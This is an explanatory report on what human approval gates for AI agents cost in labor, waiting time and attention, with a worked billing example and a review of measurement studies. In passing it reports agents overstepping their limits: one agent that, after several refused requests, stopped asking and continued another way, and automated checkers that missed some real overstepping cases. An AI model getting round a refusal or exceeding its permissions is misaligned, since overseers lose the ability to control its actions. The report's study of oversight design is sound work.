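# The cost of human oversight in approval-gated AI: labor, waiting time and attention

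## What an approval gate is and what it costs

An approval gate is a point at which an AI system stops until a person approves, edits or rejects what it proposes. Gates belong to bounded designs, which are AI systems that propose, draft or answer but cannot act on their own beyond fixed limits. Some bounded designs need no gate, such as a program that suggests driving routes but cannot drive. A coding assistant has a gate if it can read files freely but must ask before changing one. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, its coding assistant Claude Code asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file, and users accept nearly all of these requests.

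An approval gate is one form of human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. An operator who watches a screen with a stop button at hand is also overseeing the system, but the work continues if she does nothing. At a gate, the work waits until she responds, and this default accounts for much of the labor, waiting time and attention that a gate takes.

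### One request from start to finish

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for software developers, uses the example of a customer-service agent that can cancel orders. A customer asks to cancel order 123, and the model generates a call to the cancellation function. The developer has marked that function as needing approval, so the software records an interruption instead of running it, and returns the pending request with a saved copy of the run. Once someone approves or rejects the request, the run resumes where it stopped.

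The procedure sets no limit on how long the reviewer may take. If the review is slow, the developer saves the run and continues it later. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company that offers developers similar gates, gives the typical wait as minutes for one type of request and "months or years" for another. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to have the software refuse the action if the review times out.

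Suppose the cancellation request goes to a support lead who is halfway through a refund dispute. She doesn't notice it for forty minutes. She then reads the customer's message, checks that the parcel has not left the warehouse, and approves the request. When she returns to the dispute, she has to work out again what she had already established. A week later the customer writes in because he had two open orders and meant to cancel the other one. A colleague spends half an hour fixing the mistake.

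A log of this would probably show only one approval. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of code review at a financial-technology startup, found the same thing in real records. The platform stored a single approval where, according to one engineer, an agent had read the code, a person had checked the agent's findings, and a person had then made a decision. Approvals are therefore easy to count, but the count gives little idea of the work behind them.

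### The five costs

A gate creates five costs:

- Active oversight time is the minutes in which a person is occupied with instructing, checking or correcting the AI.
- Interruption brings a resumption cost, which is the time and accuracy lost in returning to the task that the request broke into.
- Waiting, or latency, is the elapsed time from the moment work is ready to proceed until it does proceed, whether or not anyone is working on it.
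- Declining attention lowers the catch rate, the share of faulty or dangerous proposals that a reviewer stops, as more and more requests go by.
- Displaced work is whatever the reviewer would otherwise have done, and its opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of that time.

The support lead's one mistake doesn't show that attention is declining, because a fresh reviewer misses things too. A decline shows only over many requests. Whatever the cause, the missed error leads to rework, which is human time spent repairing errors that passed review. In the example, the employer pays for the time spent reading, the colleague does the rework, and the customer waits. Records kept by the support department alone would leave out the customer's wait.

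Pricing the five items separately and adding them up can also give the wrong total, because active minutes and displaced work are partly the same time. If the reviewer's wage equals the value of her best alternative work, charging for both counts that time twice. If that work is worth more than her wage, the wage alone understates the loss.

Waiting time can also rise while attention falls. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews. Review latency rose 3.5-fold while inline comments fell by 22 percent. Comments are only a proxy for scrutiny, but a manager who saw just the longer review times could easily have taken them for greater care.

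### The cost gap

The cost gap is the difference in total cost between a gated system and a more autonomous one doing the same work. The comparison makes sense because a developer can often build both from the same model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. It sorts agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Under this scheme, a highly capable agent that must consult its user before each action still has low autonomy.

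Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a similar distinction years earlier, in a passage quoted in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best, but the tool displays the answer while the agent carries it out. In this view, the cost gap is the cost of putting a person between the calculation and the action.

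"Doing the same work" is the difficult part of the definition. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in 6. Lijo argues that the comparison should cover both workflows until someone uses the output, and should consider the time saved alongside the errors let through. On that view, the second analyst's 28-minute saving shifts work to whoever later finds the wrong figures. Likewise, a comparison of gated and autonomous systems that stops when a change takes effect leaves out the time spent correcting errors afterward. This almost guarantees that the autonomous system appears to need less labor.

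Autonomous systems also have oversight costs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says that removing stepwise supervision moves the labor of verification to other stages. Someone has to decide beforehand what the system may do, the system has to keep enough evidence for a person to detect trouble, and someone has to validate the result afterwards and repair unintended effects. The extra cost of a gate is therefore never simply the reviewer's wages. It can even be negative, if the errors the gate would have stopped are expensive enough.

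Anyone choosing between a gated and an autonomous system needs at least a rough idea of how large the gap between them is. If the gap is small, the gate provides protection with little loss. If it is large, users and competitors have a lasting reason to remove the gate. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, expects a large gap, partly because of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to that step's share of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole system more than twice as fast. As the AI improves, the human accounts for a larger share of the delay. This argument is sound about speed but settles less about total cost, because it leaves out the value of stopping errors.

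*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human code review is no longer worthwhile. It cites a figure of 10 to 15 percent of working hours spent on review at large organizations, and calls the delay a tax on software teams. Whether that is too much time depends on which defects reviewers still catch, which the figure doesn't measure.

The largest published figure concerns whole economies. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models one world in which AI only assists people and another in which it can replace them. The world with autonomous agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points. Sytsma presents the results as an upper bound because the model assumes that the safety problems of autonomous AI have been solved. The model also ties growth in the assistive world to human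 population growth, and much of the result follows from that assumption. The figure indicates how strong the economic pull towards autonomy might be, but it is of very little use to a company deciding whether a person should approve its refunds.

Companies sometimes add a gate. Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after a disruption in December 2025 to AWS Cost Explorer, which its cloud customers use to track their spending. Amazon attributes the disruption to a misconfigured role and denies that AI caused it. A senior employee told the *Financial Times*, The Stack reported, that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule was about agents. Whatever the cause, the rule takes up reviewers' time on a continuing basis, and Amazon adopted it after an event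 that it describes as extremely limited.

### Cost, price, labor time and elapsed time

A price is what someone pays for a unit of something, such as a dollar for one run of an AI or a wage for an hour of work. A cost is everything anyone gives up to get a result, including things that have no price, such as the time the customer spends waiting for a cancelled order.

Labor time is the time people spend working, and elapsed time is the clock time between two events. A six-minute review that begins three hours after the request takes six minutes of labor and has an elapsed time of three hours and six minutes. Halving the review time would cut both by three minutes, which is half the labor time but less than 2% of the elapsed time.

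*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) contains such a breakdown for AI-run physics analyses, each of which took roughly 10 hours of wall-clock time. It separates the agents' computing time, idle waits caused by usage limits, and the human review that followed a gate. The idle waits delayed the result even though no person was working and no analysis was running.

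*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) similarly separates the time a task waits before a reviewing team starts on it from the service time, when the team is busy with it. One can fall without the other, so a firm that measures only how long each review takes can report an improvement while its customers wait longer.

Labor also has to be counted separately from money spent on the AI. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) divides the human work needed to use and supervise an AI by the human work the task would take without it, and enters the AI's operating cost separately. A ratio above 1 means that people work more with the AI than they would alone, however cheap the AI is to run. Lijo likewise reports minutes and dollars in separate columns, because the exchange rate between them depends on the setting. A buyer eventually has to choose a rate and should state it explicitly.

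### The billing case

The calculations here use an invented example, the billing case. A company has an AI prepare changes to its billing system, such as correcting one customer's tax rate or adding a discount rule for another. No change takes effect until a reviewer approves it. All the figures are assumed, and different figures would produce a different cost gap.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
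| Changes prepared by the AI | 60 a day, arriving at random over 8 hours |
| Reviewer | one person, paid 90 dollars an hour |
| Review time | 6 minutes per change on average |
| AI running time | 12 minutes per change |
| Price of the AI | 1 dollar per change |
| Cost of waiting | 20 dollars per change-hour |
| The same change by hand | one hour of a person's time |
| Autonomous version | changes go live at once, and a person inspects every tenth afterwards |

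A change-hour is one change held up for one hour, so three changes that wait in the reviewer's list during the same hour make three change-hours. The 20 dollars represent whatever the delay costs the company, for instance because invoices go out late. This is perhaps the hardest of the figures for a real company to supply.

Two of the entries describe variation. Changes arrive at random, so several can come within a few minutes and then none for half an hour. The 6 minutes are an average, and some changes will take the reviewer much longer. The single reviewer is a simplification, but less artificial than it looks. Bartolucci and Vivo also treat their team as one server, and they base its capacity on the scarce staff who can review, such as senior staff, rather than on the whole team.

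Sixty approvals a day is a heavy load compared with the startup in *Who Approved This?*, where engineers' accounts gave a median of 6.5 approvals per reviewer on days when they approved anything. Those reviews were of software changes and may well take longer than 6 minutes each. The billing reviewer is closer to someone whose main job is approving.

The AI takes 12 minutes and costs a dollar with or without a gate. Both figures matter when the company compares the AI with doing the work by hand, but they cancel out when it compares the gated version with the autonomous one. The remaining difference depends heavily on how the company adds it up, so the same assumptions can make the gap look modest or very large.

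The table gives no error rate for the AI and no catch rate for the reviewer, so one can calculate the minutes the gate uses and the delay it adds, but not what it prevents. This omission matters more for the autonomous version, where nine in ten changes go live without review and a mistake in one of them stays in the billing system until a customer or an accountant finds it.

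## Approving single actions, plans or finished results

The billing reviewer makes one decision per change, after the change is finished but before it goes live. In other systems, a person approves a plan before the AI starts, or clicks "allow" at every step. People call all three human approval, but they require different numbers of decisions and let reviewers catch errors at different points.

A coding assistant asked to write a new discount rule might produce one plan, 40 tool calls and one result. A tool call is a request by the model to use software, for instance to read a file or run a command. In this example, 18 of the calls read or search files, 12 edit files inside the project, and 10 run commands or reach outside it.

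| Arrangement | Decisions on this task | What the reviewer has to know | What can still be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | up to 40 | what this step does and why the task needs it | everything in the step, since it has not run |
| Approving the plan | 1 | the goal, the system and the alternatives | everything, though later steps may depart from the plan |
| Reviewing the finished result | 1 | the whole change and its purpose | the change, but not every side effect of making it |
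| Watching and interrupting | none required | the state of the work at each moment | steps that have not run yet |
| Inspecting a sample afterwards | 0.1, at one task in ten | the same as for a finished result, often days later | only what is reversible after use |

### Five arrangements on one task

Approving each action gives the finest control but requires the most decisions. Claude Code exempts reading and searching, so 22 of the 40 calls need approval. Exempting edits inside the project as well would reduce that to 10. In the billing case, with 40 calls behind each change, approving every call would mean 2,400 decisions a day, or one every 12 seconds for eight hours. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

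Each decision looks small because the prompt contains so little information. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, prompts show commands but not their effects on files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it authorizes all the code inside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, concludes that the usual prompt, a raw command on one line, carries the least information, while plans and previews of file changes carry the most. The reviewer has to supply the missing context. A refusal also stops only the one action. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way.

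Approving a plan takes one decision, made when changing course is easiest. The reviewer has to understand the goal and the system well enough to notice what is missing, which takes far more knowledge than judging a single command. Even with a sound plan, an agent can get individual steps wrong. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and found that the most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it carried out. In one case, the log gave a start date of July 4 while the screenshot showed July 9.

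A person can also check at points along the way. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places these checks to minimize the user's total time. When a check reveals an error, the user returns to the last verified step, inspects each later step until she finds the first wrong one, and corrects it. The agent then redoes everything from there. Suppose step 12 of the 40 goes wrong. If the user checks only at the end, she inspects 12 steps and the agent redoes 29. If she checks after every tenth step, she makes three more checks but discovers the error at step 20, so she inspects only two steps and the agent redoes nine.

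In an experiment with 48 participants, checks placed by this model cut completion time by 13.54 percent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. The experiment used simulated agents with preset errors. The model also assumes that the agent can redo any step that went wrong, so it doesn't account for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

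Reviewing the finished result is one large decision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, of whom 55 percent found large or multi-file changes difficult to review and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. A reviewer who rejects the code loses little but time, but rejecting it doesn't undo what the agent did while writing it. A command may have deleted data or exposed a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who review code carefully also don't necessarily approve actions carefully. Among those who closely reviewed most or all generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

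Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls made through the company's public interface for developers and found that 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. The company's own model classified the calls. At that rate, three tasks of 40 calls each would include about one irreversible action. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would therefore take very few human decisions, if software could identify them reliably. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a program that sorts tools by their consequences, so that a user can forbid a whole category. The program failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in a forbidden category.

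Watching the system work requires no decisions, but it takes as long as the run itself, and the watcher can stop only the steps that haven't happened yet. Six of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' first study said that being able to take control left them unsure when to check. Inspecting a sample takes the least effort. In the autonomous version of the billing case, a person checks six of the day's 60 changes. If three of the 60 were wrong, the sample would include one of them about every three days, which is enough to show over a few weeks that the system makes mistakes.

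Developers mix these arrangements. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69 percent interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, 52 percent check the result at the end, and 31 percent review changes step by step. Half also set limits in advance. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found the same preparatory work among 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). A count of decisions made during the task omits this preparatory work.

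### What users of Claude Code approve

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, a product it sells. The newest figures are in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), a post that defends a decision to remove most approval prompts. The post doesn't say how many prompts or plans its percentages are based on.

According to the post, users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans. An earlier Anthropic post put the approval rate for prompts at 93 percent. On the example task, 22 prompts with a 3 percent refusal rate would produce 0.66 refusals on average, and one plan would produce 0.39. Prompts therefore lead to more refusals per task, but a person answers about 33 prompts for each refusal, compared with fewer than three plans. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't by itself show that people read them more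 carefully, because a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

Many users have turned off some or all of the permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Anthropic puts the share with a rule allowing any shell command at 5 percent, and the share with a rule allowing a whole interpreter, such as Python, at another 43 percent. The two kinds of rule allow nearly the same actions, because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The 97 percent figure therefore covers only the requests that still reach a person.

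In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

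Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which newcomers approve each step while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. This interpretation is plausible but uncertain. The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, pointed out that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run without interruption. A higher interruption rate also doesn't necessarily mean that people stop dangerous actions more often, because they interrupt for many reasons. In 32 percent of cases the user wanted to supply missing context or corrections, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up earlier, and Anthropic notes that its default settings pushed newcomers towards step-by-step approval. The company concluded that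 requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily adding safety, a conclusion that also suits its commercial interest.

### Why people approve nearly everything

Perhaps most requests are harmless, and a careful reader would approve them too. Or perhaps people have stopped reading. The approval rate alone can't separate these explanations. Let *b* be the share of requests that a person ought to refuse, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless requests that she refuses anyway. Then:

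approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

If *f* is zero, an approval rate of 97 percent means that *bc* is 3 percent. This rate could come from a perfect reviewer who receives 3 bad requests in every 100, or from a reviewer who receives 30 and catches only 3.

Yan's experiment shows how much the approval rate depends on the mix of requests. In it, 113 participants without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The participants who decided on every action approved 94 percent of the necessary ones and 40 percent of the excessive ones, or about 73 percent overall. At the same rates, they would have approved about 94 percent overall if only one request in a hundred had been excessive. People can evidently approve nearly every request and still be reading them. But these participants saw plain-language descriptions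 in a session of about 11 minutes, while developers see raw commands all day.

Developers say they read permission requests selectively. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. More than three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents may well overstate their diligence. If their answers are roughly right, the same developer may study a deletion request and then approve the next ten test runs with little scrutiny.

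Better data could settle how much each explanation contributes. A company could measure the catch rate, *c*, by planting requests it knows are dangerous and counting the refusals. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, and most approved the planted command. Specialists could then judge a random sample of the requests that ordinary users approved. Their verdicts, combined with *c*, would give an estimate of *b*. Response times would also help, because someone who reads the requests should spend longer on a command that deletes a database than on one that lists a folder.

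Reading approval prompts takes labor and rarely changes anything if nearly all requests are harmless. If people click prompts away without reading them, they spend almost no labor but are still interrupted, and the prompts give almost no protection. Asking less often clearly helps with harmless requests, but it makes up for careless reading only if people give the remaining prompts more attention.

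### Automated checkers

To solve this, Anthropic uses software to evaluate the requests. Its auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, except for users who had already chosen another setting. On October 22, the company announced that most of its Claude apps would follow.

On the example task, the 18 reads and 12 edits inside the project run unchecked, and a separate model judges the other 10 calls. This model sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the assistant's explanations, so those explanations can't sway the verdict. A quick filter checks the calls first, and only those it flags get a slower second check. After a block, the assistant tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, manual approval resumes.

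In Anthropic's early tests, auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

Human time doesn't fall in proportion to the number of prompts. In Yan's experiment, participants who had a model approve the routine requests answered 44 percent fewer prompts (10 instead of 18) but spent only about 16 percent less time (120 seconds instead of 142), probably because the prompts the model handled were quick to answer.

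Other work moves to a different time or place. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests, or proposed code changes, in the morning. He no longer approves each command, but someone has to review the pull requests. An engineer at the software company Gusto still verifies every call by hand when he works on production systems. With auto mode, a manager at Garner Health no longer maintains lists of permitted commands by hand, but he now has to maintain a rule that keeps the system from approving messages to other people.

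The seller chose to feature these customers, and none of them measured the minutes. Anthropic also claims that adopters on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests. If that is true, reviewers have more finished results to check.

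## Active oversight time and how it is measured

To find its cost gap, a company can first measure active oversight time, the minutes people spend instructing, checking or correcting the AI.

### What counts as active time

Active oversight time has six parts. In the billing case, they might look like this:

| Part | Example | Where it leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | telling the AI which customer's tax rate to correct | the text of the instruction, but not the thought behind it |
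| Reading output | comparing the proposed rate with the customer's address | an open window, some scrolling |
| Testing | producing a trial invoice | the billing system's own log |
| Correcting | changing a wrong rate before approving it | edits to the proposal |
| Documenting the decision | writing a note for the auditor | the saved note |
| Later rework | refunding a customer who paid the wrong tax | a support ticket, often without the number of the change |

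The 6 minutes of review in the billing case cover the middle four parts. Instructions are written before the review and rework is done after it, often by people in other departments, so the company has to add the time for both to get the full figure. The autonomous version has the same parts, with less reading and probably more rework. The company has to measure both versions to find the difference in cost, because measuring only the gated one shows just how busy the reviewer is.

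Active oversight time is hard to measure when a reviewer does other work while watching an AI. Suppose she spends an hour answering email while the AI works in another window, and she has to be ready to stop it if something goes wrong. She is on duty for the whole hour, but she isn't occupied with the AI for all of it. One solution is to measure how much watching slows her other work. If she normally answers 15 messages an hour and manages 10 while watching, then watching has taken a third of the hour, or 20 minutes. The company should record the full hour separately as time on duty, since she couldn't have spent it in a meeting.

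A check that someone would have made anyway counts as active oversight time but isn't extra work. Suppose a reviewer spends 6 minutes on each changed tax rate, and an accountant was already spending 2 minutes checking each one before invoices went out. The gate adds 4 minutes of work per change if the accountant stops checking because the reviewer now does it, and 6 if she continues. The company can tell how much work the gate adds only by looking at what people did before it existed, or at what a similar team does without one.

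The time spent building a monitoring tool is spread over all the changes it is used to review. Suppose an engineer takes 40 hours to build a page that shows each proposed change beside the customer's contract. If the company uses the page for 12,000 changes, the building time adds 12 seconds to each. If the company abandons the page after 600 changes, it adds 4 minutes to each. Nobody knows the final number of changes while the engineer is working, so it is safer to report the 40 hours as setup time and divide later. The time developers spend setting limits before an agent starts can be reported the same way.

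### What logs record

Telemetry is the record that software keeps of its own use, such as clicks, open windows and approvals. It covers every item, costs very little once it is running, and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But it records only events, and reviewers do much of their checking between one event and the next.

Suppose a reviewer opens a billing change at 10:00, scrolls through it for two minutes, and then touches nothing for nine. She then edits a line and approves the change at 10:12. Subtracting the opening time from the approval time gives 12 minutes, while dropping every gap longer than two minutes gives 3. If she spent six of the nine quiet minutes getting coffee and the other three reading the customer's contract on paper, her active time was 6 minutes, half the first estimate and twice the second.

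At 60 changes a day, the first method would give 12 hours of review in an eight-hour day, an obvious error. The second would give 3 hours, which looks plausible, so a cutoff that is too short is harder to notice than one that is too long.

Overlapping windows also inflate the total. If a reviewer has two changes open from 10:00 to 11:00, adding up the windows gives two hours, but the reviewer has worked for at most one. Work outside the logged program has the opposite effect, because the billing system doesn't record, for example, a phone call to the customer about the tax rate.

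Researchers who study electronic health records have a similar problem, since a chart can stay open while the doctor is talking to the patient. One way to check the logged time is to have an observer time the clinicians directly and compare the totals.

Measuring oversight time from approval events causes a subtler error, because people don't always finish checking before they accept. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Reading Between the Lines*, using an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as programmers typed. Twenty-one programmers each spent about 12 minutes on a small coding task, then immediately watched a recording of their session. The recording was split into segments wherever a suggestion appeared or the programmer acted on one. The programmers labeled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion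 or verifying one, which produced 3,137 labels in total.

Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before thinking it through, for instance because Copilot offered a function line by line and they wanted to see where it was going. For these suggestions, the time before acceptance averaged 3.25 seconds, with a median of 1.99. Including the checking they did afterwards raised the average to 15.21 seconds and the median to 6.48. Programmers later edited 53 percent of these suggestions, compared with 18 percent of those they had verified first. Even when they had checked a suggestion before accepting it, they checked it again 19 percent of the time.

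Verifying suggestions took 22.4 percent of session time, more than any other activity, and writing new code took 14 percent. The labeling rules probably lowered the figure for verifying, because a segment in which a programmer checked a suggestion and then typed new code counted entirely as writing. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest, since today's agents propose whole changes rather than a few lines. But a log that stops timing at acceptance would still leave out any checking that follows.

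Checking after approval is also riskier at an approval gate than with code suggestions. A programmer can delete a poor suggestion seconds after accepting it, but a support lead who approves a cancellation before reading the customer's message may find that the order is already cancelled. In both cases, a log that ends at the approval omits the later checking, so the review appears quick and cheap.

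Copilot's log also counted an accepted suggestion as a success even if the programmer soon removed it. Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions remain in the code after a set period, such as 10 minutes. A billing department could similarly count the approved changes that nobody reverses within a month.

### What an observer sees

In time-motion observation, someone watches a person work, live or on a recording, and assigns each stretch of time to an activity. This fills many of the gaps in a log, because the observer can see when the person takes a phone call or leaves the desk. But the method is slow and expensive, and people may work more carefully when they know someone is watching.

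In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) used screen recordings in a randomized trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant whose changes the user accepts or rejects.

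Labelers watched 143 hours of recordings and sorted the time into 27 activities, to within about 10 seconds. The researchers then discarded recordings that showed cheating, had broken video, or differed in length by more than 20 percent from the time the developer reported. This left 74 recordings, 44 of them from tasks on which the developer could use AI.

In those 44 recordings, developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 percent waiting for it. The 74 usable recordings average 68 minutes, so 9 percent is roughly six minutes per task. This is only part of the active oversight time, because writing prompts was counted separately, and so was testing, which included tests of code the developer had written by hand. A second developer also typically reviewed the finished code before it went into the project. The trial measured the first developer's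 time before and after that review, but not the reviewer's time.

Recordings capture effort that a log of accepted changes would miss. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the changes that Cursor generated. One of them spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw everything away and did it by hand. A company that counts review time only for accepted changes would leave out that hour.

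Waiting is hard to classify even on video. One developer said he never waited more than about 20 seconds, which is too short to start anything else, so he stayed occupied with the AI. Another used Twitter while waiting. It makes sense to count a wait as active time if the person can't use it for other work, and as latency otherwise.

In a screen recording, a developer studying a proposed change without scrolling looks much like one who is thinking about something else. METR's labelers had separate codes for thinking and for stepping away, but they often had to choose between them from a still picture. Developers appeared idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when they could use AI, and they may have spent some of that time checking its work.

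By their own labels, programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' study spent 34.3 percent of their time checking and editing suggestions, nearly four times METR's figure. Their short exercises with constant suggestions differ in many ways from the real work on familiar projects that METR measured, so the labeling method explains at most part of the difference. But programmers who label their own sessions know what they were thinking about when nothing moved on the screen, which an outside labeler has to guess.

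The choice of recordings can also distort the result. METR's labelers began with the shorter ones so that they could finish more. Many developers didn't record when making small changes after a review, so the recordings probably understate this kind of correction. Similarly, an observer who watches a billing reviewer for a morning would miss the rework, because someone else does it weeks later.

### What people report

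People can record their minutes after each task or estimate at the end how much time the AI saved them overall. METR collected both in its trial, and one measure showed that the AI saved time while the other showed that it added time.

Developers reported how many minutes they spent on each task. By this measure, work took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and after finishing, they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent.

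The researchers calculated the effect with an equation that allows for the difficulty of each task:

log *T* = *a* + *bA* + *d* log *F* + error

*T* is the time the task took, and *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. *F* is the developer's forecast, made before the random draw, of how long the task would take without AI. The percentage change in time is *e*^*b* − 1, so a *b* of 0.174 corresponds to the 19 percent slowdown. The forecast matters because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, so a simple comparison of average times would have shown a 34 percent slowdown.

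On tasks with recordings, the minutes developers reported for each task implied a slowdown of 24 percent, close to the 25 percent implied by the length of the video. METR told developers to count working time but not waiting time. If someone waited three days for a review and then needed 20 minutes to make the requested changes, only the 20 minutes counted. Corrections after review were recorded separately and averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

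METR paid the developers $150 an hour, which gave them a reason to round up their hours. This would distort the comparison only if they rounded up more on tasks with AI.

The overall estimates are much less trustworthy. Developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual time, but they were wrong about how AI affected that time. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, says in Davison's IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the work doesn't fully explain this. People may judge time partly by effort, since some developers said that working with AI felt easier. A reviewer who finds approvals tedious could make the opposite mistake and overestimate how long they take.

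In Mozannar and colleagues' study, 17 of the 21 programmers agreed that Copilot had helped them finish faster. Nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so there is no way to check whether they were right. A company that asks its reviewers once a year how much time they spend on approvals also gets unverified impressions.

The 19 percent slowdown comes from experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. It compares working with AI to working without it, so it doesn't estimate the gap between a gated and an autonomous system. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, and ran into problems that affect anyone measuring oversight today. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the new data gave an unreliable signal.

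The main problem was that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. Those who expected the most from AI were therefore probably missing from the data. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

In the same update, METR (2026) estimates that developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks AI tools in late 2025 probably sped up this kind of work. The estimates support this only weakly because both intervals include a slowdown, and METR's argument relies largely on which developers were missing from the study.

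METR also found its time measurements unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. If a person instructs one agent, glances at another and then corrects a third, it is hard to say which task each minute belongs to. Recording the minutes for each task worked reasonably well when people did one task at a time, but many supervisors now switch between several.

A later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems by fixing the human time in advance. The researchers gave every participant eight hours of active time to make the same program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, and because there was only one task, nobody had to divide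 the recorded time between tasks.

The pilot compares two models rather than two forms of oversight, and METR describes such notes as unpolished. But a company could use the same design to measure the cost gap. It could give a gated and an autonomous billing system the same number of human minutes and count the correct changes each produces.

### A minimum protocol

A company can get a usable figure by logging every item and observing a small sample. Each entry in the log needs the time, the person and the number of the change. At a minimum, the log should record when:

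- someone starts and finishes writing the instruction;
- the AI finishes its proposal, so that it is ready for review;
- a person opens the proposal, switches away from it or returns to it;
- she scrolls, types, edits the proposal or runs a test;
- she approves or rejects it and finishes documenting the decision;
- anyone later reverses or repairs the change.

Latency is the time between a proposal being ready and someone first opening it. After that, active time should accumulate only for the proposed change in the window the reviewer is using, so that no minute is counted twice. If the reviewer considers several changes together, the log can record one session and divide its minutes among them. The autonomous version needs the same log for its sampled inspections and repairs.

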